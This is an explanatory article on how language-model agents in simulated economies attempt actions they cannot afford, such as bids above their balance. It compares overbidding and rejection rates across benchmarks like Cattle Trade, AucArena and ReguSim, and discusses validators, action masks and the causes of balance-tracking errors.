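# Infeasible actions by language-model agents in simulated economies, and the checks that prevent them

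## Simulated economies and the actions their rules allow

A simulated economy is a computer program in which artificial agents earn, make, buy and sell things under fixed rules. Economists and game companies use such programs to test a tax, an auction format or a shop price before introducing it to real people. Many researchers now use large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, to make the agents' decisions. The text a model generates may not match what is in the agent's account. For example, an agent with no materials may order an upgrade that needs them, and a bidder with 9 tokens may offer 12. An *infeasible action* is one whose preconditions are not met in the current situation. Some authors call it illegal or invalid.

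Simulated economies are older than language models. In the simplest kind, each agent follows rules that a programmer wrote. In others, such as the one in *The AI Economist* (2020), agents learn by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. That economy has four agents, which walk around a grid, gather wood and stone, and trade them for coins in an open market. Building a house uses one wood and one stone and earns the builder between 11.3 and 22.2 coins, depending on skill. Each agent is a neural network that assigns a probability to every entry on a fixed list of actions, so its output is always readable. Unless something stops it, the agent can still choose an action it lacks the resources to take.

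Language models give simulated agents more freedom and more ways to fail. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) reviews simulations in which a language model makes the agent's decisions by taking in what the agent perceives, keeping a memory and forming actions. Their search of one database in August 2026 returned 1,266 records on the subject since 2023. A recent economic example is *Diagon* (2026), a simulated labour market where agents post contracts and submit sealed bids, each with a price and a written proposal. No agent may carry out its own task, so all value has to pass through trade. Among other outcomes, *Diagon* reports inequality in the agents' final balances, which means little unless those balances are correct.

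### One turn

The *engine* is the program that runs the economy. It stores the *state*, which is everything recorded at a given moment (balances, stocks, prices, open orders). It also applies the rules and carries out actions. The language model is outside the engine and exchanges text with it.

*Who Should Know What?* (2026), a study of information design in economies of language-model agents, gives a simple example of the exchange between the engine and a model. The setting is a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both name prices. On a buyer's turn, the engine sends the model a description of the market. There are three buyers and three sellers, each can trade one unit, the item is worth a stated amount to this buyer, and a bid outside the range from 0 to that amount is invalid. The model must answer in JSON, a standard text format made of labelled fields, with one sentence of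 reasoning and a number. A parser, a short piece of code, extracts the number, and the engine can then check it against the range. Once everyone has submitted, the engine pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on, for as long as the bid is at least as high as the ask. Each pair trades at the midpoint of its two prices.

Suppose the item is worth 10 to the buyer. If the buyer bids 8 and the seller asks 6, they trade at 7 and the buyer's payoff is 3. A bid of 12 can be parsed, but it breaks the rule against bidding more than the item is worth. An answer that discusses the market without giving a number contains no bid to parse.

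That auction lasts one round and gives the buyer no budget. In an economy that runs for many rounds, the engine also writes each result into the *ledger*, its record of every balance and transfer. The next turn starts from the new balances.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Economic Simulation for Massively Multiplayer Online Games through Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, built an economy of this longer kind. It imitates an online game in which many players share one persistent world, and the authors call their language-model player MMOAgent. At each step the agent receives a text that lists its inventory, the assets it has placed in escrow for the auction, the auction's open orders and prices, the resources lying nearby, and messages from other players. The choice of action then follows

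a_t = CoT(pf, obs_t, mem_t, fb, Θ)

where pf is the agent's written personality profile, obs_t the text just described, mem_t its memory, fb the feedback on what it last tried, and Θ the parameters of the language model. CoT stands for chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model write out its reasoning before it decides.

### The feasible set and the budget constraint

Let A be the set of all actions the engine knows, and s the current state. Each action has preconditions, conditions that the state must meet before the engine can carry the action out. The feasible set is

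A(s) = {a ∈ A : every precondition of a holds in s}

and an infeasible action is one that belongs to A but not to A(s). The dependence on s is what makes the problem awkward. The list of actions stays fixed all game long, while the part of it that an agent can use changes with every purchase, and sometimes with other agents' purchases too.

An upgrade in Xu and colleagues' game consumes 1 material, 1 experience and 1 token, and raises the player's capability score by 10. Upgrade is therefore in A(s) only if the agent has at least one of each. One agent in the paper has 7 currency (real money, not yet spent in the game), 0 experience, 0 material and 9 tokens, with 10 more tokens in escrow. It cannot upgrade because it lacks both material and experience. Buying material at the auction would not be enough, because players cannot trade experience.

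The game has seven named actions, and the example inventory sorts them like this:

| Action | What it does | In the example state |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Walks to the nearest resource and collects it | Feasible: one material and one token lie nearby |
| Recharge | Turns 1 currency into 10 tokens | Feasible: the agent has 7 currency |
| Shop | Buys the resource the agent lacks most from the game's own store | Depends on the store's price |
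| Auction_Buy | Bids for material | Feasible up to the available balance |
| Auction_Sell | Offers material for sale | Infeasible: no material |
| Upgrade | Consumes resources to raise capability | Infeasible: no material, no experience |
| P2P | Writes a reply in a negotiation with another player | Uses up no resources |

For purchases the precondition takes the form of a *budget constraint*. If an agent places orders for quantities q at prices p, then

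Σ p·q ≤ available balance

where the *available balance* is what the agent holds minus what it has already committed to open orders or escrow. The sum matters. Two bids of 6 tokens each look affordable to an agent with 9, but together they come to 12.

If the agent in the example bids 12 tokens for one material, the bid is feasible only if the agent can draw on its escrowed tokens, which would give it 19 tokens to spend instead of 9. Xu and colleagues list escrow on a separate line from inventory but don't specify whether agents can bid with escrowed tokens. In the code behind *The AI Economist* for a *continuous double auction*, a market where orders can arrive and match at any time, the engine moves the coins for a bid from the inventory into escrow so that the agent cannot spend them on something else. If a new bid exceeds the coins left in the inventory, the engine does nothing with it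 and sends no message. The game economy also runs a continuous double auction with escrow, so the same rule probably applies there.

Under that rule, the agent can bid at most 9 tokens. The inventory line already excludes the 10 escrowed tokens, so subtracting them from the 9 would be a mistake. The bid of 12 would be feasible after one Recharge, which would bring the inventory to 19 tokens. Many infeasible actions are likewise sensible steps taken in the wrong order.

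Escrow also means that an agent's spending power can change while it does nothing. In *The AI Economist*, an agent with 20 coins that bids 8 for a unit of wood and 7 for a unit of stone has 5 coins left to spend and 15 in escrow. If the wood bid matches an older ask of 6, the trade takes place at 6 and the engine returns the other 2, so the agent can spend 7. If the stone bid finds no seller, it expires after 50 time steps by default and the 7 coins come back. An agent that relies on its earlier arithmetic instead of the latest state will get these figures wrong.

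### Malformed output, infeasible actions and poor choices

A model's answer can fail in three ways, which need different remedies. *Malformed output* is text that the parser cannot turn into any action, such as broken JSON or a paragraph that never names a move. An infeasible action parses, but the current state does not allow it, as with Upgrade in the example. A poor choice is feasible but serves the agent badly. When the agent in the example looks at the auction, nobody is selling material, the highest standing bid is 8 tokens and past deals have averaged 7.6. A bid of 9 would be legal but wasteful, because a free unit of material lies nearby. The agent in the paper saw this and chose Task. An engine can catch the first two failures mechanically, but it has no rule against the third.

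Researchers who test language models in games and tool use make much the same distinctions under other names. *GPTNT* (2026), which has models cooperate in a bomb-disposal game, separates structural failures, where no usable action can be extracted from the answer, from semantic failures, where a well-formed answer specifies an action the game cannot execute. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, includes all three classes: output that does not parse, tool calls that name a nonexistent tool or use invalid parameters, and formally valid actions that conflict with the goal.

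Many published figures combine the classes, which makes them hard to use. *MINDGAMES* (2026), an arena of strategic games, counts missing actions, wrong formats and broken rules all as invalid actions. Rule violations make up 10.4% of the errors in one column of its results and 100% in another. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), too many "wrong actions" was the most common reason for a game to break off, accounting for 64.79% of such failures, and the paper concludes that most failures came from models unable to call the right tool, not from illegal moves. A stricter answer format might have rescued many of those games, but it would not help an agent that tries to use goods it does not have.

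Even a count limited to illegal actions can consist mostly of errors unrelated to money. The engine in *Age of LLM* (2026), a two-player strategy game with a partly hidden map, rejected 295 of 5,258 actions, or 5.6%. About a third of the rejections concerned map cells that the player could not see, and another 19% concerned units that the player did not own or that did not exist. Insufficient credits were among the remaining causes. The 295 also include 14 actions of a type the game does not have. These belong with malformed output, even if their JSON is valid, because they have no preconditions for the engine to test.

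### What the MMOAgent study found

Xu and colleagues wanted a test bed for game designers, who can rarely try out economic policies on live players. They started from an existing simulation of game economies and added public and private chat so that agents could haggle directly. To give the agents personalities, they grouped the records of 16,294 players of a NetEase game and had GPT-4 write a profile for each group, from the "casual gamer" to the "spending enthusiast". The agents keep their ten most recent steps in a short-term memory and store moves that led to success in a long-term one. They periodically review their recent play and write a new strategy.

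Two parts of the design directly affect whether actions are feasible. The first is the list of seven actions. When the model chooses "Task", ordinary search algorithms find the resource and the shortest path to it, so the model never has to steer step by step. The second is the verifier, a set of checks built from the game's rules that tells the agent whether its action succeeded and, if not, why. An agent that tries to recharge without currency gets a failure message giving lack of currency as the reason, and this message becomes the fb term in the next decision. The verifier was added because, without feedback, the model may repeat a plan that has already failed.

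Ten agents were tested together in a world for 200 steps, five times, at three levels of resource abundance. The main score is capability, which an agent raises by upgrading.

| Agent | Rich | Moderate | Scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMOAgent (GPT-3.5) | 121.0 | 80.4 | 75.0 |
| MMOAgent (Llama3-8B) | 104.0 | 76.2 | 68.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.4 | 72.6 | 51.8 |
| Hand-written rules | 84.0 | 68.0 | 58.4 |
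| Reflexion | 51.0 | 39.2 | 35.2 |
| ReAct | 47.0 | 37.4 | 32.0 |
| Random choice | 35.0 | 34.0 | 31.0 |

ReAct and Reflexion are general methods for language-model agents. ReAct alternates written reasoning with actions, and Reflexion adds a self-review, triggered here when an agent has not improved for ten steps. Both did badly. ReAct finished only one point above an agent that picked its actions at random in the scarce world. MMOAgent beat Reflexion by 70 points in the rich world, or about seven more upgrades per agent at 10 points each.

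The study gives no evidence that the verifier contributed to that lead. The ReAct agents also received feedback from the environment. The study attributes the gap to memory and planning, and its ablations (repeat runs with one component removed) take out short-term memory, long-term memory or the periodic review, but never the verifier. The largest drop in the rich world came from removing long-term memory, which lowered the score to 108.4. The appendix varies only the memory settings. A low score also does not show whether an agent spent its turns on rejected upgrades or on legal actions that led nowhere.

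According to the paper's discussion of limitations, the agent may still generate illegal actions, "like upgrading without resources or overbidding in auction without enough tokens". The paper attributes this to the model's tendency to hallucinate, or produce statements with no basis in fact. These are attempts, which the verifier is meant to catch before they take effect. Neither the main text nor the appendix gives their rate. Agents also tended to choose Task, the conservative option, according to the same passage. Task consumes nothing from the inventory, so an agent that mostly chooses it will seldom overspend, whether or not it keeps track of its balance. Both language models in the study are also far behind those of late 2026, so a rate measured on them would be a poor guide to current ones.

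In a run with 30 agents, material sold for an average of 6.86 tokens at auction and 6.46 in direct trades, and the auction price rose and fell with the gap between demand and supply (a correlation of 0.67). Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that the simulation reproduces a basic law of economics. That evidence holds only if the agents had the tokens they bid, because an engine that let them bid more than they had would record demand that no one could pay for, and the price would respond to it. Taillandier and colleagues warn more generally that small errors by single agents can grow into distortions of the whole simulated society. They favour placing the model inside an explicit, rule-based engine, but they also warn of "physics washing", where a rigorous environment makes agents seem credible even though nobody has validated their behaviour.

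### Three points where a fix can act

A designer can fix the form of an action before the model answers. A *structured action space* replaces free text with a list of typed actions and named arguments, like the seven actions in Xu and colleagues' game. This mainly reduces malformed output. The agent can still choose an infeasible action, such as Upgrade when it has nothing to upgrade with.

The set of actions offered to the agent can also change with the state. An *action mask* removes infeasible actions before the agent chooses, so the agent in the example would not see Upgrade or Auction_Sell. Xu and colleagues mention an "adaptive action space" for their rule-based comparison agent but do not describe one for MMOAgent.

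The last chance to stop an infeasible action comes after the agent chooses it and before the ledger changes. A *validator* checks the proposed action against the rules and the current state. The engine also needs a *rejection rule* for actions that fail this check, such as skipping them or asking the model again. MMOAgent's verifier runs at this stage.

The auction code of *The AI Economist* blocks infeasible bids in three ways. With default settings, its price list runs from 0 to 10 coins, so no agent can bid 12. If an agent has 9 coins, an action mask removes the bid of 10. If that bid still reached the engine, the inventory check would drop it.

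## How often agents attempt actions they cannot pay for

Researchers can measure how often agents attempt unaffordable bids only if the engine allows the attempts and records them. An action mask prevents this measurement by hiding those bids. The clearest record of such attempts comes from a card game about livestock.

### Overbidding in Cattle Trade

*CATTLE TRADE* (Müller and Müller, 2026) adapts the card game Kuhhandel, in which players compete to complete sets of four animal cards. Four players start with 90 coins each. On each turn, a player either auctions the next card from the deck or challenges an opponent for an animal they both own. Seven language models and three simple programs played 242 games in all.

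In each round of an auction, every player bids or passes, and the engine lets players bid more than they have. After a player's first overbid, the engine shows that player's wealth to everyone and restarts the auction. A second overbid in the same auction removes the player from that auction. The software also has a faster auction that lowers overbids to the amount the player has, but Müller and Müller used the version that leaves overbids unchanged so that they would stay visible.

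Before each bid, the prompt gives the model its exact total, for example 170 coins, and the money cards that make it up. The prompt also includes the sentence "You may bid more than you can pay" and describes the penalty. The rules therefore allow a model to exceed its budget, and it could in principle overbid on purpose to force a restart. Müller and Müller treat every overbid as an error.

The rate is the share of auctions in which an agent at least once bid more money than it had. It covers 98 of the 242 games, 70 with only language models and 28 in which one model faced the three programs.

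| Agent | Auctions with an overbid | Average bid ÷ value of the full set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.00% | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.35% | 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.43% | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.47% | 1.44 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.49% | 1.03 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.87% | 0.31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.20% | 2.52 |
| TrackerAgent (program) | 0.00% | 1.14 |
| SetRaceAgent (program) | 0.00% | 0.83 |
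| EconomyAgent (program) | 0.00% | 0.67 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite overbid most often and finished last. Its bids averaged two and a half times the value of the complete set. But a tendency to bid high doesn't explain the overbids, because Claude Haiku 4.5 made the lowest bids relative to value and still had the second-highest overbid rate.

The counts behind these percentages are small. The deck has 40 cards, so a game has at most 40 auctions. A rate of 1.20% therefore means at most one overbid auction every two games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played only 14 games, so its 0.43% represents at most two or three overbid auctions. Gemini 3 Flash had no recorded overbids in about 50 games, but even 2,000 auctions without an overbid would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.15%. Müller and Müller give no confidence intervals for these figures.

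The three programs never overbid because they work on exact numbers and follow fixed conditions. The language models had to find their balance in a text and had no instruction to check it before bidding. Müller and Müller acknowledge that the prompt or misread numbers may have caused some of the overbids. All seven language models were inexpensive and ran at low reasoning effort, so the table gives no rate for the strongest models of 2026. Malformed output stayed below 1% for every model, and the engine handled it separately with a retry.

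Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite also kept opening challenges after it had spent its money. In a challenge, the attacker places money cards face down, and the opponent either accepts them unseen or makes a counter-offer. In one game the model challenged for a goose with no money at all, and the opponent could beat the offer with 10 coins. The rules allow an offer worth nothing because it can work as a bluff, so the engine did not reject the challenge and it is not counted in the 1.20%. The challenge was a legal but poor choice, and it came from the same failure to consider that the model had no money.

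### AucArena, an earlier measurement

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is*, counted unaffordable bids in a simulated auction house called AucArena. Three bidders compete for ten items, sold one at a time at starting prices from $1,000 to $5,000. Each bidder has a budget of $20,000 or $40,000 for the whole sale. The price of an item rises until only one bidder is left, and each new bid must exceed the last by at least 10% of the starting price. Each experiment ran ten times.

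A *failed bid* in AucArena is one that is too low to beat the standing bid or too high for the bidder's budget. The study also counts *belief errors*. The full history of the sale would not fit into the model's input, so the model keeps a short summary of its remaining budget, its profit and who has won what. A belief error is a mistake in that summary. The auctioneer, a rule-based program, records each error and corrects it so that the sale can continue. The error rate is

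F / (C + F)

where F is the number of failures and C the number of correct actions. Because the auctioneer eventually corrects every failure, C stays the same however often a model fails.

GPT-4 had the lowest error rate, 0.21%, or one failure for about every 475 correct actions. It is unclear from the paper's discussion whether this rate covers bids, beliefs or both, and the other models' rates appear only in a chart. One of those models, LLaMA-2-13b, had no failed bids, but only because it withdrew every time, so error rates need to be reported alongside how often each model bids.

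The corrections also make AucArena easier for agents than most simulated economies. If a model believes it has $8,000 left when it has $5,000, the auctioneer soon corrects it. Without that correction, the same error could lead to several bids the model can't afford.

### Economic benchmarks with newer models

*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models $80,000 each to run a simulated import and export shop. Each model buys stock, sets prices, pays for advertising and answers customers through more than 60 tools. Over ten runs per model, the share of failed tool calls ranged from 0.05% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 1.23% for MiniMax M3. The share was 0.07% for Claude Fable 5 and 0.10% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

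These rates do not measure how often agents overspent, because a failed call may be malformed, infeasible or a repeat of an earlier mistake, and Pan and colleagues do not publish the split. The number of calls also varies widely between models. MiniMax M2.5 made 194 calls per run and failed on 0.95% of them, or about two. GPT-5.5 had a lower failure rate, 0.76%, but made 4,600 calls per run, so about 35 failed. GPT-5.5 still kept its starting capital in all ten runs, while MiniMax M2.5 finished last with an average of $20,856.

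The trading simulation in *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating unaffordable orders from other errors. It gives each model $100,000 and 30 decisions over ten simulated trading days. The model can buy, sell, hold, short (sell borrowed shares) or buy back shares it has shorted. The engine rejects an order if it breaks a market rule, such as a ban on reselling shares on the day of purchase, if the model lacks the cash or the shares, or if a new short position would be too large for the model's capital. Malformed answers end the session and do not count as rejected orders.

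| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders rejected | 8.9% | 11.5% | 18.9% |
| Orders that broke a market rule | 8.0% | 11.5% | 11.8% |
| Remainder: cash, holdings or short exposure only | 0.9% | 0.0% | 7.1% |
| Sessions with no orders at all | 42.5% | 10.7% | 17.2% |
| Orders rejected, leaving out those sessions | 15.5% | 12.9% | 22.8% |

The first, second and fourth rows are published figures, and the other two are calculated from them. The third row comes closest to a rate of unaffordable actions for recent models, but it is only approximate. It includes attempts to sell shares the agent did not have, and it excludes unaffordable orders that also broke a market rule, which Luo and colleagues count as rule violations. Even so, the models differ widely. Almost all of the rejected orders from Claude Fable and GPT-6 Astra broke a market rule, while more than a third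 of Kimi K3's were rejected only because the agent lacked the resources.

The last two rows show a milder form of the LLaMA-2-13b problem. Luo and colleagues average the rejection rate over sessions and count a session without orders as zero. GPT-6 Astra placed no orders in 42.5% of its sessions, which lowers its average. Among sessions with at least one order, its rejection rate is higher than Claude Fable's.

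Rejection rates also varied with the wording of the prompt. GPT-6 Astra had 14.6% of its orders rejected when the prompt told it to be aggressive and 3.2% when told to be conservative, while Kimi K3 had 28.8% and 9.0% rejected. The aggressive and conservative groups traded on different price paths, which may account for some of the difference. The standard prompt also omitted some facts that the engine checked, such as how many shares the agent had bought that day. When Luo and colleagues supplied all of these facts, the rejection rates hardly changed (7.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.3% for Claude Fable), but they had too few matched sessions to rule out an effect.

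*Age of LLM*, the strategy game with mines and credits, gives only an upper limit on how often agents attempt actions they cannot pay for. The share of actions that were illegal ranged from 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 8.6% for Grok 4.3. About 58% of the illegal actions came from hidden or outdated information, so less than 2.4% of all actions could have been illegal because the agent lacked credits.

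*ProcureGym* (2026), a simulation of bulk drug purchasing, measured infeasible bids by sellers. The agents are drug companies that must not bid below their own costs, and they broke this rule in 1,470 of 112,150 recorded responses (1.31%). The paper attributes these bids to small inaccuracies that appear as companies lower their prices towards cost over many rounds. The agents erred when they were close to the limit on their bids, and an agent with little money left is similarly close to the limit on its spending.

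Other economic benchmarks reject unaffordable actions, but their papers don't report how often. *EcoGym* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, in three simulated businesses. In the vending business, the engine rejects any stock order that costs more than the agent's cash, but the paper gives no rejection rate. It says only that GPT-5 Mini made "negligible invalid actions" in a different business, a simulation of freelance work. Xu and colleagues gave no rate for MMOAgent either.

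### Why the rates do not form one ranking

Both *Business Arena* and *Age of LLM* tested Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the *Business Arena* shop, Flash has the lowest failure rate of all 15 models, at 0.05%, and Pro has 0.33%. In the *Age of LLM* strategy game, Pro has the lowest rate, at 1.1%, and Flash has 4.9%. Flash's rate is nearly 100 times higher in the strategy game, and the order of the two models reverses. These results don't contradict each other, because the studies count different events and divide them by different totals.

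| Study | What counts as a failure | Divided by | Rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Müller | A bid above the agent's total money | Auctions | 0–1.20% |
| Chen and colleagues | A bid too low or over budget, or a wrong belief | Correct actions plus failures | 0.21% (GPT-4) |
| Pan and colleagues | Any unsuccessful tool call | All tool calls | 0.05–1.23% |
| Luo and colleagues | An order that breaks a market rule or lacks resources | Submitted orders, averaged over sessions | 8.9–18.9% |
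| *Age of LLM* | Any illegal action | Actions | 1.1–8.6% |
| *ProcureGym* | A bid below the seller's cost | Recorded responses | 1.31% |

The published rate for Cattle Trade is per auction, and an auction can contain many bids. In one, DeepSeek v3.2 raised its own bid from 10 to 850 coins over 49 rounds in which nobody else was bidding. An overbid in such an auction would count once, however many affordable bids came before it, so a rate per bid would be lower. The rate for *Business Arena* is per tool call, and the total includes calls that cannot fail for lack of money, such as price lookups. The models also wrote scripts that made calls for them, so one decision could add hundreds of calls to the total. The rate for *ReguSim* is per order, and a decision to hold does not count as an order. GPT-6 Astra mostly held, so its rate would have been several times lower if Luo and colleagues had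 divided by decisions.

Rates also depend on whether the prompt lists the allowed actions. *LUDOBENCH* (2026) gives models the rules of the board game Ludo and leaves them to work out the legal moves. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model, chose an illegal move about 40% of the time, while DeepSeek-Chat and Claude 3.5 Haiku did so less than 1% of the time. In the card game of *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), the prompt lists every legal move. Gemma-4-31B named an illegal one 21 times in 135,319 decisions, or 0.016%, and Qwen3-30B never did. The games and the models differ, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to the list. Still, comparing a study that lists legal moves with one that does not puts the models in the second at a disadvantage. Cattle Trade combines the two approaches, with a prompt that lists the valid opponents for a challenge but sets no ceiling on bids.

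The number of recorded errors also depends on what happens after a failure. In the Colonel Blotto game of *MINDGAMES*, where players divide a fixed number of troops between battlefields, a player loses after two invalid actions in a row, so any errors the model would have made later are not counted. AucArena instead keeps a bidder in the sale after a failure.

Some rejected actions are not errors by the agent. In a test from *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a simulated customer asks for a transfer of $1,000 from an account that holds $180. The agent submits the amount to a checking tool, which reports insufficient funds. The customer then changes the amount to $50, and the agent transfers it. The benchmark scores this as a complete success, although a count of failed calls would include the $1,000 request. Failures can also start outside the simulation. In *Legal Is Not Good* (2026), a benchmark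 built on a new strategy game, one run became invalid because the account that paid for a model's answers ran out of credit, and the referee program had treated each missing answer as the end of a turn.

### What a small rate adds up to

Most of the rates above look negligible for a single decision, but a simulation contains many decisions. If each one is infeasible with probability p, and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one infeasible action in n decisions is

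1 − (1 − p)^n

If decisions are independent, an agent that attempts an infeasible action in 0.5% of them, a rate close to the middle of the Cattle Trade table, has about a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 200 decisions (1 − 0.995^200). At a rate of 1.2%, the chance is 91%. At the 0.016% that Gemma-4-31B reached with a list of legal moves, it is 3%. To keep the chance below 5%, an agent would need a rate below about 0.026%.

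Several agents reach 200 decisions quickly. Xu and colleagues ran ten agents for 200 steps, which makes 2,000 decisions. At 0.5% each, a run of that size would contain about ten infeasible actions on average, and a run without any would be very rare. (The Cattle Trade rates are per auction, so using one as a rate per decision is only an illustration.)

The average of one infeasible action per 200 decisions holds whether or not the decisions are independent, but the 63% chance that a run contains at least one assumes independence. There is good reason to doubt that assumption. An agent with a wrong idea of its balance is likely to keep overspending until something corrects it, as Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did when it kept opening challenges with no money. If infeasible actions always came in clusters of four, the average would still be one per 200 decisions, but they would fall in fewer runs,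 and the chance that a run contains any would drop to about 22%.

The risk also changes with the state of the economy. In one run of *Business Arena*, GPT-5.5 had no cash on day 19 and about $90,000 in stock, so any purchase that required cash would have been infeasible. On average, Qwen 3.7 Max used at most 22% of its starting capital, which left it far more room for error. If each decision has a 1% chance of being infeasible in half of all runs and no chance in the other half, the average is again 0.5%, but only 43% of runs of 200 decisions contain an infeasible action.

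Feedback can instead make the formula underestimate the chance of at least one infeasible action in a run. An agent that learns from its first rejection makes fewer mistakes afterwards, so its average over the whole run understates the risk at the start. A published average is not enough to tell these patterns apart. A study would also have to report how many runs contained an infeasible action and when in the run each one occurred.

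## Why a model chooses an action its own balance rules out

When an agent with 9 tokens bids 12, the engine's log records the bid and the rejection, but not the mistake that led to the bid. Several mistakes can lead to the same bid, and they need different remedies. The table gives an example of each, using the same 9-token balance, and the kind of evidence for it.

| Cause | Example | Evidence |
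|---|---|---|
| Losing track of the balance | It still believes it has 15 tokens, its balance before an earlier purchase | Controlled experiments |
| Adding up orders wrongly | It bids 6 and 5 and takes the sum to be within budget | Controlled experiments on sums, not on orders |
| Reading a total | It holds 20 goods and offers 3 units of wood, but only 1 of the 20 is wood | One transcript |
| Ignoring committed funds | It counts 10 tokens in escrow as spendable and bids 12 | Transcripts and a small experiment on related errors |
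| Acting on an outdated state | It orders at the price of 9 it saw earlier, which has since risen to 11 | One transcript of a related error |
| Not applying a known rule | It reads a price of 12 and a balance of 9 and orders anyway | One transcript, and experiments that do not isolate this cause |
| Never having been told the rule | The engine charges a fee of 1 token that the prompt omits, and the agent bids 9 | One inconclusive comparison |

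### Losing track of the balance

If the prompt does not state the current balance, the agent has to work it out from earlier turns. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version of this task that required no planning and no outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned every word a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven models, was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors.

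A model that got each step right with a constant probability of 99% would have a better-than-even chance of a perfect record for about 69 turns (ln 0.5 / ln 0.99), much longer than the models in the experiment lasted. Those models became less accurate as they went on, partly because the record grew longer. To find out what else caused the decline, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong. The more errors it contained, the more often the models got turn 100 wrong. One error in a balance therefore makes the next more likely, which is further reason to doubt that infeasible actions are independent of each other. Larger models kept a correct total for longer, but their own earlier errors still made them less accurate. Those errors did not affect models that reasoned at length before answering.

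The record also contains every earlier balance, and a model can pick the wrong one. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) wrote texts that change a variable's value several times, and asked models for its current value. Of the 333 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, 331 were old values of the variable. The model was nearly perfect on equally long texts without changes, so length alone did not cause the errors.

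Guo and colleagues traced these errors to attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier part of a text counts towards the next word. In their simplified model, the probability of copying a value equals its share of the attention. If the current balance gets twice as much attention as each of five old balances, the model copies it with probability 2/(2 + 5), or 29%. Guo and colleagues corrected most of the errors in real models, without retraining, by shifting attention towards the current value.

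Stronger models also lose track of state, but after more operations. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 read 40 logs of 2,048 operations each and answered a question about each one's final state. Sol got 9 right and Opus got 18, though the length limit cut off 9 of Opus's answers. When the prompt included a snapshot of the current state, both models got all 40 right. In Cattle Trade, the prompt gives the bidder's total before every bid, so losing track of the balance is an unlikely cause of the overbids there. It better explains the belief errors in AucArena, where the models kept their own summary of their budget.

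Agents can also misjudge what their own actions do to the state. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tested how well seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, predicted the state after an action. With reasoning on, they were right 99–100% of the time when the action changed nothing, but only 19–25% of the time when it changed something. A purchase always changes something, although a single balance is probably easier to predict than a whole environment. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) covers newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. They did well on two simpler classes of tracking puzzle, but their accuracy on two harder classes fell to chance once the input reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

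A wrong balance also affects later decisions. In the bank-account test of *CaveAgent* (2026), one instruction is to pay off a loan if the balance is larger than the debt, so an error in the interest on turn 2 can lead to a wrong repayment on turn 16.

### Adding up several orders

The prompt in the trading simulation of *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) warns agents that the budget constraint covers all their orders together, but the agents still have to add up the orders.

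In *WMIP*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on sums of about this length. In one item, Leo, James and Carol start with 15, 18 and 15 points. Carol gives Leo 2 points, and Leo then loses 2 and another 3. The model has to answer with only Leo's final score, 12. The models got 84.9% of single-step calculations right, but only 31.7% of items with three to seven updates. Llama-3.3-70B solved all 90 single-step problems but only 31 of the 60 longer ones. Accuracy was 52.4% when one update affected the person whose score was asked for, and 18.2% when four or more did.

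When Hou and colleagues asked the models to write out their steps, accuracy on the longer items rose to 88.0%, and 12 of the 18 models got all 60 right. Allowing longer answers without that instruction helped much less, so most of the gain came from the instruction. The larger model did better than the next smaller one in its family in five of six comparisons and tied in the sixth, but writing out the steps made more difference than size.

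Sinha and colleagues found a similar benefit when they had models add up many numbers in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not manage four steps without written reasoning. Its reasoning counterpart, R1, managed over 100, and GPT-5 over 2,100. Both experiments used plain additions and subtractions. An agent placing orders must also multiply each price by a quantity and realise that it needs to check the sum.

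### Mistaking a total for the stock of one product

An agent may check a correct figure that has no bearing on its action, as seems to have happened in a run described in *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026). In the simulation, one agent runs 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days. It starts with 40,000 yuan and can stock any of 1,372 products. It pays for goods when it orders them, and they reach a shared warehouse about three days later. Staff must visit a machine to stock it from the warehouse, which costs 35 yuan per machine per day. Unsold goods expire after 30 or 90 days.

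Shi and colleagues based customer demand on six months of sales from 99 real machines and hid the demand model from the agent. They ran each of five language models three times at its highest reasoning setting and compared them with a program that restocks by fixed rules. The score is the agent's final cash plus the cost of its unexpired stock.

| Agent | Final score (thousand yuan) | Shelf space filled | Tool calls per run |
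|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309.4 | 88.9% | 3,950 |
| Rule-based program | 211.0 | 64.7% | 1,624 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148.4 | 60.7% | 670 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133.9 | 82.4% | 2,118 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103.0 | 32.5% | 1,013 |
| Kimi K3 | 91.5 | 42.3% | 517 |

All 15 runs ended with more than the starting capital. Only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program, and it did so in all three of its runs.

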